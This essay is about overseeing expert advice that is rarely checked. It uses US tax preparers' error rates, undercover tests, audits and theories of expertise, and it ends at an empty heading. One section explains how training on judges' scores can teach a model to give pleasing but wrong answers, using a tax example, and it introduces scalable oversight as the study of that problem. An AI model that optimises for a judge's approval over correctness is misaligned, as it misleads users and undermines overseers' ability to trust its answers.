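# Overseeing AI advice in domains where expert answers are rarely checked

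## What it means for expert advice to be rarely checked

Expert advice is rarely checked when a correct answer exists, or at least one that a specialist could defend, but hardly anyone compares the advice with it because doing so is too expensive or happens too late. Much of what accountants, lawyers, doctors and financial advisers tell their clients is like this to some degree. Tax preparation in the United States is unusually well documented. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some returns at random, government investigators have posed as clients, and both have found frequent errors. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar difficulty because they train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, including answers that those people cannot readily verify.

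### A piano tuner's tax return

Suppose a self-employed piano tuner works in her customers' homes, takes some payment in cash, and does her bookings and accounts at a desk in a spare bedroom where relatives sleep when they visit. For tax purposes she is a sole proprietor, someone who owns an unincorporated business alone. She asks a tax preparer what income she has to report and whether she can deduct the cost of the room.

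The tuner must report all her income, including cash. Whether she can deduct the room is harder to answer. The IRS's *Business Use of Your Home* (2025) requires a taxpayer to use a specific area of the home exclusively and regularly for business. It gives the example of an attorney who gets no deduction for writing briefs in a den where the family also relaxes. Relatives sleep in the tuner's bedroom, so she can't deduct the whole room, but the area can be smaller than a room and needs no permanent partition. The corner with the desk might therefore qualify if nobody uses it for anything else. Earning her money elsewhere doesn't rule out the deduction, since the IRS accepts the home office of a plumber who does only paperwork there, as long as no other fixed place serves that purpose. A preparer may claim too much by asking only whether she has a home office, or too little by rejecting the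 deduction as soon as she mentions that relatives sleep there.

The sums are small. Under the simplified method that Kiplinger describes, the deduction is $5 per square foot, so she could deduct $750 for a 150-square-foot bedroom. If income and self-employment taxes take about a quarter of each extra dollar she earns, the deduction would save her a little under $200.

Few people are in a position to check whether the preparer got the return right. The tuner knows who sleeps in the room but has never heard of the exclusive-use test. The preparer presumably knows the test but has only the tuner's word for the facts. A second preparer could review the return the same week, for another fee, but would have the same problem. IRS computers compare returns with records from employers, banks and other payers at very little cost per return, but no such record exists of cash from a householder or of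 a bed next to a desk. The remaining option is an audit. The IRS has put the cost of an audit by mail at about $150, in an account that uses fiscal 2018 data. That is close to the full amount at stake over the room, and a letter asking for receipts probably wouldn't reveal the visiting relatives anyway. An auditor who came to the house might learn of them, but at greater expense and perhaps two or three years after the tuner filed.

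### From interview to audit

A tax preparer normally interviews the client, enters the figures into software, signs the return and files it electronically with the IRS. Preparers must include with their signature an identification number that the IRS issues to everyone who prepares returns for pay, though some, known as ghost preparers, leave it off. The client remains responsible for the return. As the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, points out in *Increase Awareness of the Need for IRS Oversight of Paid Federal Return Preparers*, clients can owe extra tax, penalties or interest, or lose a refund, because of a preparer's mistakes.

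The IRS accepts most returns as filed. According to *Compliance presence*, an IRS overview of its checks, the agency looks for math and clerical errors before it pays refunds, and it matches returns against the forms that employers and other payers send in. These automated checks reach far more people than audits do. In fiscal 2025 the agency closed 987,460 cases that began with a mismatch, about twice its number of completed audits. But the automated checks miss income that payers don't report. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport 1% of income where payers both report it and withhold tax, 6% where payers report it but mostly withhold nothing, and 55% where there is little or no reporting, as with most sole proprietors. That last figure has changed little since 2001, when sole proprietors understated their net income by 57%, according to an IRS estimate cited in *Tax Gap* (2007) by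 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Both figures show how much misreporting can go unseen, but they cover people with and without preparers, so they don't show who was at fault.

The IRS picks some returns for audit at random and more by computer screening. The screening compares a return with norms for similar returns, which the IRS derives from audits of a random sample. Other audits start from a business partner's return, or from a local project aimed at particular preparers. The IRS conducted by mail 81% of the audits it closed in fiscal 2025. If the examiner proposes more tax and the taxpayer disagrees, the IRS sends a formal notice, and the taxpayer has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court.

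The IRS also has limited time to check a return. It can usually assess more tax only within three years of the due date or the date it received the return, whichever is later. The limit is six years for a taxpayer who omitted more than 25% of gross income, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, and there is no limit for fraud. If the tuner left out enough cash, her return could stay open twice as long as her neighbor's.

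The IRS audits few individual returns. People filed 161 million of them for tax year 2021, the latest year for which the usual three-year limit on audits has passed. By September 2025, the IRS had audited or begun to audit about 510,000 of them, or 0.3%. The rate was 0.5% for 2017. It also varies with the filer's circumstances: 6.6% for people with incomes of $10 million or more, 0.7% for those who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a refundable credit for low-income workers with complicated eligibility rules, and 0.2% for almost everyone with an income between $25,000 and $500,000. The rate for 2023 is 0.1% so far, but the IRS can still audit more of those returns.

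The IRS may not open many audits. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax, the IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than the year before. The division responsible for small businesses and the self-employed, which includes the tuner, put new audits on hold from March to September. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the inspector general expects more of the effect of the staffing cuts to appear later.

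Even a completed audit can overstate or understate the tax owed. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) corrects its estimates of individual underreporting for income that auditors failed to detect. It also warns that appeals and lawsuits can reduce the amount an examiner first recommends. An audit is still much better evidence than a return nobody has examined.

### Who prepares the returns

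More than 85 million individual taxpayers, 57% of the total, used a paid preparer in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026). About 870,000 people held a preparer's identification number for 2025, and two-thirds of them had no professional credential. Official reports call these preparers "unenrolled."

| Kind of preparer | Number, 2025 | What they must have done | When they may represent a client before the IRS |
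|---|---|---|---|
| Non-credentialed, outside the IRS's voluntary program | 519,306 | In most states, nothing beyond getting an identification number | Generally never |
| Non-credentialed, in the voluntary program | 55,619 | Taken some continuing education and accepted standards of conduct | Only in an audit of a return they prepared and signed |
| Credentialed practitioners | 295,751 | Earned a state license or an IRS credential | In any tax matter |

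The practitioners include 209,676 certified public accountants, 65,179 enrolled agents (most of whom qualify through a three-part IRS examination) and 27,310 attorneys, with some people in more than one group. The IRS tried to require testing for everyone, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that it lacked the authority.

The voluntary program is by far the smallest of the three groups, so a client who doesn't ask about credentials will most likely get a preparer who has passed no test. Low-income clients are especially likely to. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, non-credentialed preparers handled about 82% of the paid-preparer returns for tax year 2022 that claimed the EITC, which has some of the most intricate rules for taxpayers to satisfy.

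### Four reasons an answer can be hard to check

People call an answer "hard to check" for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The obvious reason expert advice is rarely checked is expense. An investigator could find out in an afternoon whether the tuner's relatives use the corner with the desk by talking to the household, but nobody will spend that long on $200 of tax.

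Delay can be a problem even where checking is cheap. Suppose a music school pays a piano tuner $3,000 by bank transfer and reports the payment to the IRS, but her tax preparer leaves it off her return. A computer can find the mismatch at almost no cost, but only after the IRS has received both documents. She learns of the mistake long after filing, while interest has been building up, and by then the preparer may have made the same mistake for other clients.

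Then there is thin coverage, which is a fact about the whole caseload and not about any one return. The tuner's return may be no harder to audit than the return next door; the IRS simply never gets to it. At $150 apiece, auditing every individual return by mail would cost about $24 billion a year. All the audits that the agency closed in fiscal 2025, including those of large corporations, produced recommendations for $26.8 billion in extra tax. Nobody would run the system that way. (Thin coverage is also less damaging than it looks if the aim is to learn how often preparers err overall, since a modest random sample can support a good estimate.)

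Disagreement among experts is a separate issue from whether their advice is checked. To claim the corner, the tuner must use it regularly. The IRS rules out "incidental or occasional" use but otherwise tells taxpayers to weigh all the facts and circumstances. If she does her accounts there two evenings a month, one careful preparer might claim the deduction and another might refuse it from the same facts.

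Only this last kind of question, on which competent people disagree, is strictly unverifiable. More effort produces more opinions, so a checker has no settled answer to compare the advice with. When the obstacle is cost, delay or coverage, a correct answer exists, and someone with enough money, patience or staff could find it. A court can later rule on a disputed question, and its ruling then counts as the answer for that taxpayer and guides preparers in similar cases, but nobody could have verified the advice on the day the preparer gave it.

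It is difficult to say how common such questions are. According to the IRS, taxpayers rejected the examiner's conclusion in only 2.5% of the audits closed in fiscal 2025, but those audits accounted for $12.6 billion of the $26.8 billion in recommended tax. Some of those disputes will be about facts or will be bargaining, and some people accept a bill of a few hundred dollars because fighting it would cost more. Still, open disagreement seems to be concentrated in large cases. For someone like the tuner, the more likely problem is that an answer exists and no one looks it up.

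### Credence goods

A credence good is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Economists already distinguished goods that a buyer can judge by inspection from goods that a buyer can judge only by use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer can assess only by paying for more information. Its example is the removal of an appendix. The operation was worthwhile if the organ was diseased, but the patient wakes up without it in either case and has to take the surgeon's word that it was.

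The tuner encounters all three. She can judge a desk by looking at it in the shop. Her customers can judge a tuning only once they sit down to play. Even after she files her tax return, she can't tell whether the deduction was right, because the refund normally arrives either way.

The term "credence good" describes what the buyer can see, so someone else may still be able to check the quality, as a pathologist can by examining a removed appendix. It does not cover what the seller knows. In the textbook case, a mechanic who replaces a sound part usually knows that it was sound, which is why fraud is so prominent in the economics of credence goods. Tax preparation is somewhat different. A preparer who misapplies the exclusive-use test may believe the answer as firmly as the client does, and if no audit follows, neither of them finds out that it was wrong.

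### Training AI models on judges' scores

Training a language model can create the same gap between a satisfied client and a correct answer. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable but does not reliably make it answer questions well. They then have it write several answers to the same question, and a judge, either a person or another model, scores or ranks them. Because human judges are slow and expensive, developers often train a separate model to predict the scores. Finally, they adjust the first model in many small steps to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely. For arithmetic or computer code, a program can often test the answer, so developers can reward correctness directly. Elsewhere they have only a proxy, the judge's opinion, which may not reflect whether the answer is right. Suppose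 the model is trained on the tuner's question and produces both a friendly "yes" with a dollar figure and a duller reply about exclusive use. A judge who does not know the rule may well prefer the "yes", and training then makes such answers more common for every later user. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided, for instance by having a second model criticize the answer. Tax questions are useful for testing these methods because an expert with enough time can usually establish the correct answer that the judge lacked.

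## How often paid tax preparers get returns wrong

Undercover investigators have taken scripted tax cases to paid preparers several times since 2006, and the preparers have usually calculated the wrong refund. Random audits of ordinary returns found errors less often, in an estimated 60% of the returns that paid preparers completed for tax years 2006 to 2009. Neither result is a clean measure of how often American tax preparers make mistakes, because the undercover tests are small and full of deliberately tricky facts, and the audit results include clients' mistakes as well as preparers'.

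### What counts as an error

An error rate is the share of examined returns that contain errors, so it depends on what counts as an error. IRS auditors count a return if they change the tax due or the refund by any amount. Undercover investigators compare the preparer's refund with one that tax specialists worked out in advance. Some investigators also count procedural errors, such as a missing signature, which may not affect the refund.

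In early 2014, GAO sent investigators to 19 randomly selected offices of commercial preparers in one metropolitan area, in a state that did not regulate preparers. In ten visits, the investigator posed as a waitress with unreported cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. In the other nine, the investigator posed as a married mechanic with three children at home; he and his wife both earned money on the side. GAO calculated the correct refunds with help from the Joint Committee on Taxation, Congress's nonpartisan tax staff. They were $3,804 for the waitress and $2,351 for the mechanic. Two of the 19 preparers got the refund right. The other 17 calculated refunds that ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much.

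| What counts as an error | Returns in error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refund wrong by more than rounding | 17 of 19 | 89% |
| Refund wrong by $100 or more | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Side income or tips left out | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Refund wrong by more than $1,000 | 7 of 19 | 37% |
| Preparer's identification number fake or someone else's | 4 of 19 | 21% |
| No preparer's signature | 3 of 19 | 16% |

The error rate also depends on whether one counts topics or whole returns. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, had 28 returns prepared undercover in 2008 and checked each one topic by topic. According to TIGTA's *Most Tax Returns Prepared by a Limited Sample of Unenrolled Preparers* (2008), preparers made no mistakes with wages or bank interest and did well on most credits. They handled 229 of 279 topics correctly, or 82%. But a mistake on one topic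 can make the refund or tax due wrong, and only 11 of the 28 returns (39%) had the right amount.

Breaches of procedure are a poor guide to whether the refund is right. Preparers must ask a set of questions before they claim the EITC for a client. TIGTA checked whether seven preparers did so, and none asked them all. Yet preparers handled the credit correctly on ten of the twelve returns where it was at issue. One preparer asked no probing questions, relied on the software and produced a correct return.

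Preparers can also reach the right answer by applying a wrong rule. In a 2006 test, GAO's test taxpayer was a sales worker entitled to a credit for child-care costs. None of the ten preparers she visited claimed it, and some told her she couldn't have it without the carer's Social Security number. A taxpayer who asks for the number and doesn't get it can report that and still claim the credit. In the 2014 test, neither the waitress nor the mechanic was entitled to the credit, for other reasons, and all 19 preparers correctly left it out. But many of them wrongly explained that the carer's number was required, a mistake that would have led them to the wrong answer in the 2006 case.

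Investigators who count only the worst conduct get much lower figures. TIGTA judged that 6 of its 28 preparers (21%) had acted willfully or recklessly, such as by adding charitable gifts after the client had said there were none. Georgia Watch (2024), a consumer group, reported questionable deductions by 3 of 14 preparers (21%), one of whom made up $9,562 of business expenses. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told the Senate Finance Committee that 4 of 17 tests (24%) found serious errors or fraud. Those tests were meant to check how preparers disclosed the terms of refund loans, and the tax problems were unexpected. I would not read much into how close the three percentages are, because the definitions differ.

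GAO thought that 12 of the 19 preparers it tested in 2014 might face the penalty for willful or reckless understatement. Testers can also define failings much more broadly. *Tax Time Troubles* lists a preparer's personal phone calls among the failings, along with made-up expenses.

Speck (2026), in *TIGTA*, reports that the inspector general identified more than 38,000 preparers nationwide with noncompliant identification numbers, which is a breach of procedure. They prepared more than 2.2 million returns in the 2025 season, a little under 3% of a year's paid-preparer returns. The count doesn't measure how many of those returns were wrong.

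### The undercover visits

GAO's 2006 test also consisted of 19 visits to chain offices in one metropolitan area. On ten visits, investigators posed as the sales worker, who earned extra money by babysitting and had one child at home and another living with a grandmother. On the other nine, they posed as a plumber with side jobs, a mutual fund, a child in college and enough deductions to make itemizing worthwhile. All 19 returns contained at least one mistake, and 17 had the wrong refund. Ten preparers left out the side income even though the investigators mentioned it on every visit. Several said the investigators could decide whether to report it, since the IRS wouldn't otherwise know.

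GAO's totals imply that two of the sales worker's ten refunds were correct, three were $218 too high because the preparer ignored the babysitting money, and five were $1,956 too high because the preparer also claimed the EITC for the absent child. A second opinion would have been of little use to her, because two of these preparers picked at random had a 29% chance of agreeing on a wrong refund and a 2% chance of agreeing on the right one.

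TIGTA's 2008 test covered 12 chain offices and 16 small independent ones in a single city, all with non-credentialed preparers. The auditors considered their five cases straightforward and not open to interpretation, and every preparer used commercial software. Even so, 17 of the 28 returns (61%) were wrong, and the rate varied enormously from case to case:

| TIGTA's client | Wrong returns |
|---|---|
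| Single parent whose two children lived with the parent for four months of the year | 1 of 5 |
| Divorced parent with one child and child-care costs | 3 of 6 |
| Single parent who owned a home and withdrew retirement savings early | 3 of 5 |
| Single parent who shared a home with a friend and withdrew retirement savings early | 4 of 6 |
| Married couple, one of them self-employed | 6 of 6 |

Excluding the self-employed couple's returns, exactly half were right. The only mistake in the four-month case was also the largest in the test. The preparer said the return would show the children at home all year, which turned a $98 refund into one of $6,061. A higher price did not indicate better work. The correct returns cost $153 on average and the wrong ones $190, partly because preparers tended to charge more for the self-employed couple.

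Consumer groups later ran 29 tests in Florida and North Carolina. The test clients were a graduate student and a single parent whose child spent more than half the time with the other parent. Consumerist's *Undercover Investigation Finds Serious Problems With Paid Tax Preparers* (2015) reports inaccuracies in all but two of the tests.

The latest test took place in the 2025 filing season. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit headed by Nina Olson, a former IRS National Taxpayer Advocate, published the results in March 2026. Its partners made 53 visits to non-credentialed preparers, mostly small independent businesses, in Alabama, Arizona, New Jersey, North Carolina, Oregon and Texas, and obtained 25 returns. Leddy reports in *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers* that preparers got 9 of 11 returns wrong for unmarried parents who lived together and each claimed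 one of their two children. They got all eight returns wrong for a sole proprietor with cash income.

Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers* describes the remaining case, a household of two adults and one young child. The child was only a "qualifying relative" of the client, a dependent who doesn't count toward the EITC. Every preparer treated the child as a "qualifying child" and got the refund wrong. Subtracting the other cases from the total leaves six of these returns, which brings the number of wrong returns to 23 out of 25, or 92%.

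Like the piano tuner, the sole proprietor worked partly for cash and had a home office, but he or she also had a wage job. The Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* reports that preparers left out cash income, claimed too much for the home office and invented deductions. The Center described "wildly different results on the returns."

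In 28 of the Center's 53 visits, the preparer refused to complete a return, typically because the tester had no Social Security card for a child. Refusing may well have been sensible, and preparers who insist on documents may be more careful in other ways too. If so, the 25 completed returns came from a less careful group than the preparers visited as a whole. Of all 53 visits, 43% ended with a wrong return. That would be the error rate if every preparer who refused would otherwise have got the return right, which seems a generous assumption given how the others did.

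### How much nineteen visits can show

In GAO's 2014 test, 2 correct refunds out of 19 is 11%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 33%. To find the upper end, call the true share of correct returns *p* and look for the value at which a sample of 19 would contain two or fewer correct returns only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁹ + 19*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁸ + 171*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁷ = 0.025

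The terms on the left are the chances of zero, one and two correct returns, and the solution is *p* ≈ 0.33. The lower end is about 0.013, the value at which two or more correct returns would occur only 2.5% of the time. So between 67% and 99% of returns would be wrong.

So even 19 visits are enough to reject the idea that most of these offices would have got these refunds right. They aren't enough to estimate a national rate, and GAO warned against using them for that. The calculation treats the visits as a random sample of the group being studied. GAO chose its 2014 offices at random, but only from preparers with ten or more locations in one area. TIGTA had no list of preparers to draw from, so its auditors found them by searching the internet and the phone book and by driving around the city. A formula for sampling error doesn't account for how the offices were selected or which case was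 tested, and changing the case moved the result from one wrong return in five to six in six.

A smaller doubt concerns the reference answers. In 2006 the Joint Committee on Taxation cautioned GAO that a preparer might reasonably reach a different conclusion on certain issues, or might hear slightly different facts during a visit. GAO trained its investigators to answer consistently for that reason. These differences could explain a few small discrepancies, but they can't explain many of the large ones, which came from preparers leaving out income the client had just mentioned.

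### Random audits of ordinary returns

GAO used random IRS audits to compare paid preparers' returns with self-prepared returns for tax years 2006 to 2009. An estimated 60% of paid preparers' returns had an error that changed the tax due or the refund, compared with 50% of self-prepared returns. The median additional tax was also higher for paid preparers' returns, at $354 compared with $169.

A higher error rate on paid preparers' returns doesn't show that hiring a preparer makes a return worse, because people with complicated returns are more likely to hire one. For tax year 2011, 63% of those who filed the full Form 1040 used a preparer, compared with 41% of those who filed the simplest version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that professionals and amateurs both get 30% of simple returns and 70% of complicated returns wrong. If three-quarters of the professionals' returns are complicated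 but only half of the amateurs' are, the professionals' overall error rate will be 60% and the amateurs' will be 50%. The whole gap would then come from the mix of returns.

It is unclear whether the real mix of returns differs that much. Some of the differences GAO could measure were fairly small. For example, 63% of people who itemized their deductions used a preparer, compared with 53% of those who took the standard deduction. GAO couldn't measure the full difference in complexity.

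One partial remedy is to compare the same line of the form:

| Line of the return | Wrong when self-prepared | Wrong with a paid preparer |
|---|---|---|
| Business income | 73% | 77% |
| EITC | 44% | 51% |
| Total income | 36% | 44% |
| Itemized or standard deduction | 28% | 38% |
| Education credit | 43% | 45% |
| Student loan interest | 30% | 34% |

The differences for the education credit and student loan interest were not statistically significant; the other four were. Preparers did no better than amateurs on any of these lines, and somewhat worse on several. But comparing returns line by line doesn't remove the problem, since a family with an obvious claim to the EITC and a family with a doubtful one fill in the same line.

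Audits also can't easily separate a preparer's mistake from a client's. A client who never mentions a cash job will have a wrong return however good the preparer is. Clients who want an aggressive return may also seek out a preparer who will oblige. Undercover visits are better evidence of preparers' own mistakes because the investigators know what they told the preparer. But most ordinary returns contain fewer traps than the investigators' scripts, so the audits better reflect how often ordinary returns are wrong. The difference in traps is probably one reason the audits give a lower error rate than most of the visits.

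### Credentialed preparers, volunteers and IRS staff

These tests can't show whether accountants and enrolled agents make fewer mistakes than non-credentialed preparers. GAO's 60% figure combines all kinds of paid preparers. GAO's investigators avoided law and accounting firms in both years, while TIGTA and the Center for Taxpayer Rights tested only non-credentialed preparers. TIGTA dropped two of the 30 preparers it had selected because they turned out to have credentials.

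Audits of EITC claims provide limited evidence. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the Center found that non-credentialed preparers' returns accounted for over 94% of the dollars the IRS adjusted for tax year 2021. Leddy puts the share at over 92% for the previous year. These are shares of dollars, not error rates, and non-credentialed preparers handle about 82% of paid-preparer EITC returns. If the adjustment shares also cover only paid-preparer returns, the IRS adjusted roughly three times as many dollars per return for non-credentialed preparers as for the rest. But if the IRS audits non-credentialed preparers' clients more heavily, it will find more to adjust even if the underlying error rates are the same.

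IRS-trained volunteers prepare some taxpayers' returns for free. Consumer Federation of America (2015) put the number of volunteers at 96,000 and said that they serve people with incomes of $53,000 or less, older people, people with disabilities and people with limited English. Their error rate on everyday work would be hard to compare with that of paid preparers, who see a wider range of returns, so it is better to give both groups the same scripted case. TIGTA did this in 2008 with the divorced parent and the parent whose children were home for four months. Paid preparers got 7 of the 11 returns for these cases right. According to the title of TIGTA's draft report on the volunteers, their accuracy "continues to improve," but that doesn't establish that they did better than the paid preparers.

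IRS employees at walk-in offices gave visiting inspectors incorrect advice about tax law nearly half the time, according to *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers* (Cohn, 2026). This rate isn't comparable with the error rates for prepared returns, because answering a question is a smaller job than preparing a return. Still, these employees work for the agency that administers the rules and don't earn a fee from a larger refund, which suggests that greed and a lack of credentials don't fully explain bad tax advice.

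### Which way the errors lean

Most of the errors made the refund too large or the tax bill too small. GAO and TIGTA published enough detail to add up the errors in each direction. Preparers happened to get 17 returns wrong in each of the three tests.

| Test | Too generous to the client | Too harsh on the client |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | 12 returns, $12,169 | 5 returns, $3,465 |
| TIGTA, 2008 | 11 returns, $20,626 | 6 returns, $7,798 |
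| GAO, 2014 | 16 returns, $26,491 | 1 return, $52 |

In total, 39 of the 51 wrong returns favored the client, as did 84% of the dollar amount of the errors. The errors the Center for Taxpayer Rights found in the sole proprietor's returns, such as omitted cash income and excessive deductions, would also reduce the tax.

Some of this lean toward oversized refunds comes from the scripts. A client with unreported tips and an absent child gives the preparer two easy ways to make the refund too large. The plumber in 2006 had many deductions a preparer could miss, and five of his nine returns would have had him pay too much tax. One preparer overlooked about $4,000 of property taxes. Two others chose the standard deduction when itemizing would have given him about $4,000 more to deduct.

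Intent also seems to affect the direction of errors. TIGTA attributed 11 of its 17 wrong returns to human error or misreading of the law, and six of these understated the tax while five overstated it. Of the six returns it considered willful or reckless, five understated the tax. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the natural guess that honest mistakes can go either way while deliberate misstatements usually favor the client. Auditors can't always tell the two apart, though. In 2014, two of GAO's preparers showed the mechanic what his refund would be with and without the side income, and then left the income out.

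### Whether the rate has changed in twenty years

Listed by date, the undercover results look remarkably stable, apart from TIGTA's.

| When | Test | Preparers visited | Returns in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | GAO | Chain offices, one metropolitan area | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| 2008 | TIGTA | Non-credentialed, chain and independent, one city | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| 2014 | GAO | Chain offices, one metropolitan area | 17 of 19 (89%) |
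| Reported 2015 | Consumer groups | Preparers in two states | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| 2025 | Center for Taxpayer Rights | Non-credentialed, mostly small, six states | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These tests don't form a proper time series because the preparers and the cases changed from one to the next. The consumer groups' count of inaccuracies may also include some that didn't affect the refund. TIGTA's lower rate probably reflects its easier cases, and it isn't evidence that preparers improved in 2008 and then got worse again.

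GAO's two tests come closest to a repeated measurement. Both tested chain offices with two scenarios, a low-income mother with an absent child and a couple with side income and a child in college. Preparers left out side income in 10 of 19 visits in 2006 and 12 of 19 in 2014. They claimed the EITC for the absent child in 5 of 10 visits in 2006 and 3 of 10 in 2014. Samples this small could easily miss a modest improvement. If the true rate of wrong refunds had fallen from 89% to 75%, GAO would have had about one chance in nine of finding 17 or more wrong in 19 visits. If it had fallen to 60%, the chance would have been under 1%.

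Random audits avoid the problem of changing scripts. GAO reported in 2006 that audits of 2001 returns had found many errors on paid preparers' returns, some of them more common than on self-prepared ones. Later audits found much the same. TheTaxBook's *GAO Report on Paid Tax Return Preparers*, which reproduces findings from GAO's 2026 review, states that "IRS data show similar error rates over time." A large improvement therefore seems unlikely. Preparers mishandled cash and side income in 2006 and were still doing so in 2025.

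## Why errors persist when experts get little feedback

Some paid tax preparers who keep making the same mistakes may never have learned of them. Others may know about their mistakes and profit from them, since clients like large refunds. Clients also give preparers wrong facts, and people can enter the occupation without the necessary skill. Each explanation probably accounts for some of the errors, but the remedies differ. For example, telling preparers about their mistakes would do little to stop the deliberate ones.

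### Four explanations and the errors they predict

| Explanation | Errors one would expect | What investigators and auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| The preparer never learns of the mistake | The same wrong rule applied again and again, sometimes at the client's expense, mostly where nobody checks | None of ten preparers claimed a child-care credit that was due; no mistakes with wages, many with cash |
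| The preparer knows but gains from it | Errors that enlarge refunds, mostly where nobody checks | 39 of 51 wrong returns favored the client |
| The client supplies wrong facts | Few errors when the client tells the truth | Most refunds were wrong even when investigators gave the facts |
| The preparer lacks the skill | More errors in complicated cases and among untrained preparers | Error rates varied widely by case; no good comparison by credential |

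Tax preparers get little feedback. Based on GAO's counts of preparers and their clients, the average preparer handles about 98 returns a year. At an audit rate of 0.3%, that preparer would have one client audited about every three years. If 60% of returns are wrong, the preparer would get about 200 wrong between audits. Even when a client is audited, the preparer may not hear the result, because the IRS deals with the taxpayer and most non-credentialed preparers can't represent a client in an audit.

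Errors that cost clients money are the best evidence that preparers don't know about their mistakes. A preparer gains nothing by denying a sales worker her child-care credit or overlooking a plumber's property taxes. When all ten preparers miss the same credit, and some cite the same nonexistent rule, they have probably believed it for years without anyone correcting them.

Other preparers clearly did know, including the two who worked out the mechanic's refund both ways before choosing the wrong one. But the general tendency toward large refunds is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks, because one-sided feedback can produce it as well as greed can. Clients complain when a refund is smaller than last year's and seldom when it is larger. A preparer who drops whatever provokes complaints and keeps everything else will gradually make more mistakes that increase refunds, without deciding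 to cheat, much as a judge's approval can steer an AI model toward pleasing answers.

Honest mistakes and misconduct are also hard to tell apart by where the errors occur. Honest and dishonest preparers both get wages right partly because IRS computers would expose a mistake. TIGTA's auditors tried to separate the two, attributing about two-thirds of the incorrect returns in their study to honest error and the rest to willful or reckless conduct.

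Wrong information from clients can't explain the undercover results, since the investigators told the preparers about the side income. Such information must matter more for ordinary returns, because only the client knows about most cash income. Random audits found business income wrong almost as often on self-prepared returns as on paid preparers' returns, roughly as expected if many of those errors start with the client. But preparers are partly responsible for what clients leave out, since a client is unlikely to mention that relatives sleep in the home office unless asked who uses the room.

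Lack of skill is difficult to separate from lack of feedback because each makes the other worse. Most states let anyone start preparing tax returns, and little that happens afterward reveals who does it badly. If low entry standards were the whole problem, preparers should improve with years on the job, but if preparers never learn of their mistakes, veterans should do no better than beginners on rules that neither has looked up. Giving both groups the same scripted case would help distinguish the two explanations. Training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since IRS employees at walk-in offices gave wrong answers nearly half the time.

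### What experience can teach a forecaster and a preparer

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when experience produces real skill rather than only confidence. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

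Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Long-term political forecasting failed the first condition because long-run history is too irregular to predict. Experts, however educated, did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

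Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor substitute for a track record, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one to the person who has it. They advise asking how predictable the environment is and what chance the expert has had to learn its rules. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

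The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. A kind environment gives accurate and reliable feedback, while in a wicked one feedback is absent or biased, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes a later version, in which an environment is kind if the setting where people acquire information closely matches the setting where they apply it. One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment involves an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but his predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands and was spreading the disease.

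Hogarth's example of a kind learning environment is weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, one dry day doesn't prove her wrong, but after a hundred such forecasts she can count the wet days. About 70 would mean her forecasts are well calibrated, while 50 would show that she is overconfident and by how much. The weather is uncertain but has regularities, and every day she sees an outcome that her forecast couldn't have influenced. Even so, forecasters are better at predicting ordinary temperature and rain than hail, which is rare and so gives them fewer cases to learn from, however prompt the feedback.

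The tax preparer's situation is almost the reverse. Tax law is more regular than the weather, since the same facts usually lead to the same answer, so it largely meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition. But preparers rarely learn whether a return was right. The software accepts the return, the refund arrives and the client comes back next year whether or not it contained errors. Hogarth would call this a wicked learning environment, because the little feedback preparers get mostly reflects client satisfaction.

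Tax preparers get better feedback on some parts of a return than on others. Computers catch missing wages, and clients may notice a misspelled name. We would therefore expect preparers to be good at some parts and bad at others, which is what the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Their example is company auditors, who may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid customer bills but much less so with signs of fraud.

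This theory can explain only part of why tax errors persist, because it is about intuition. Kahneman and Klein list completing a tax form among the activities that require deliberate effort. Unlike a forecaster, who can't look up tomorrow's weather, a preparer can look up the rule on home offices. Preparers who get no feedback have one less reason to look up the rules, but their errors aren't inevitable. Preparers also rely on intuition to decide which questions to ask and which answers seem too obvious to check. If the piano tuner's preparer feels certain that a room with a guest bed never qualifies, he won't read the sentence that allows a deduction for part of a room.

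### When a market can keep experts honest

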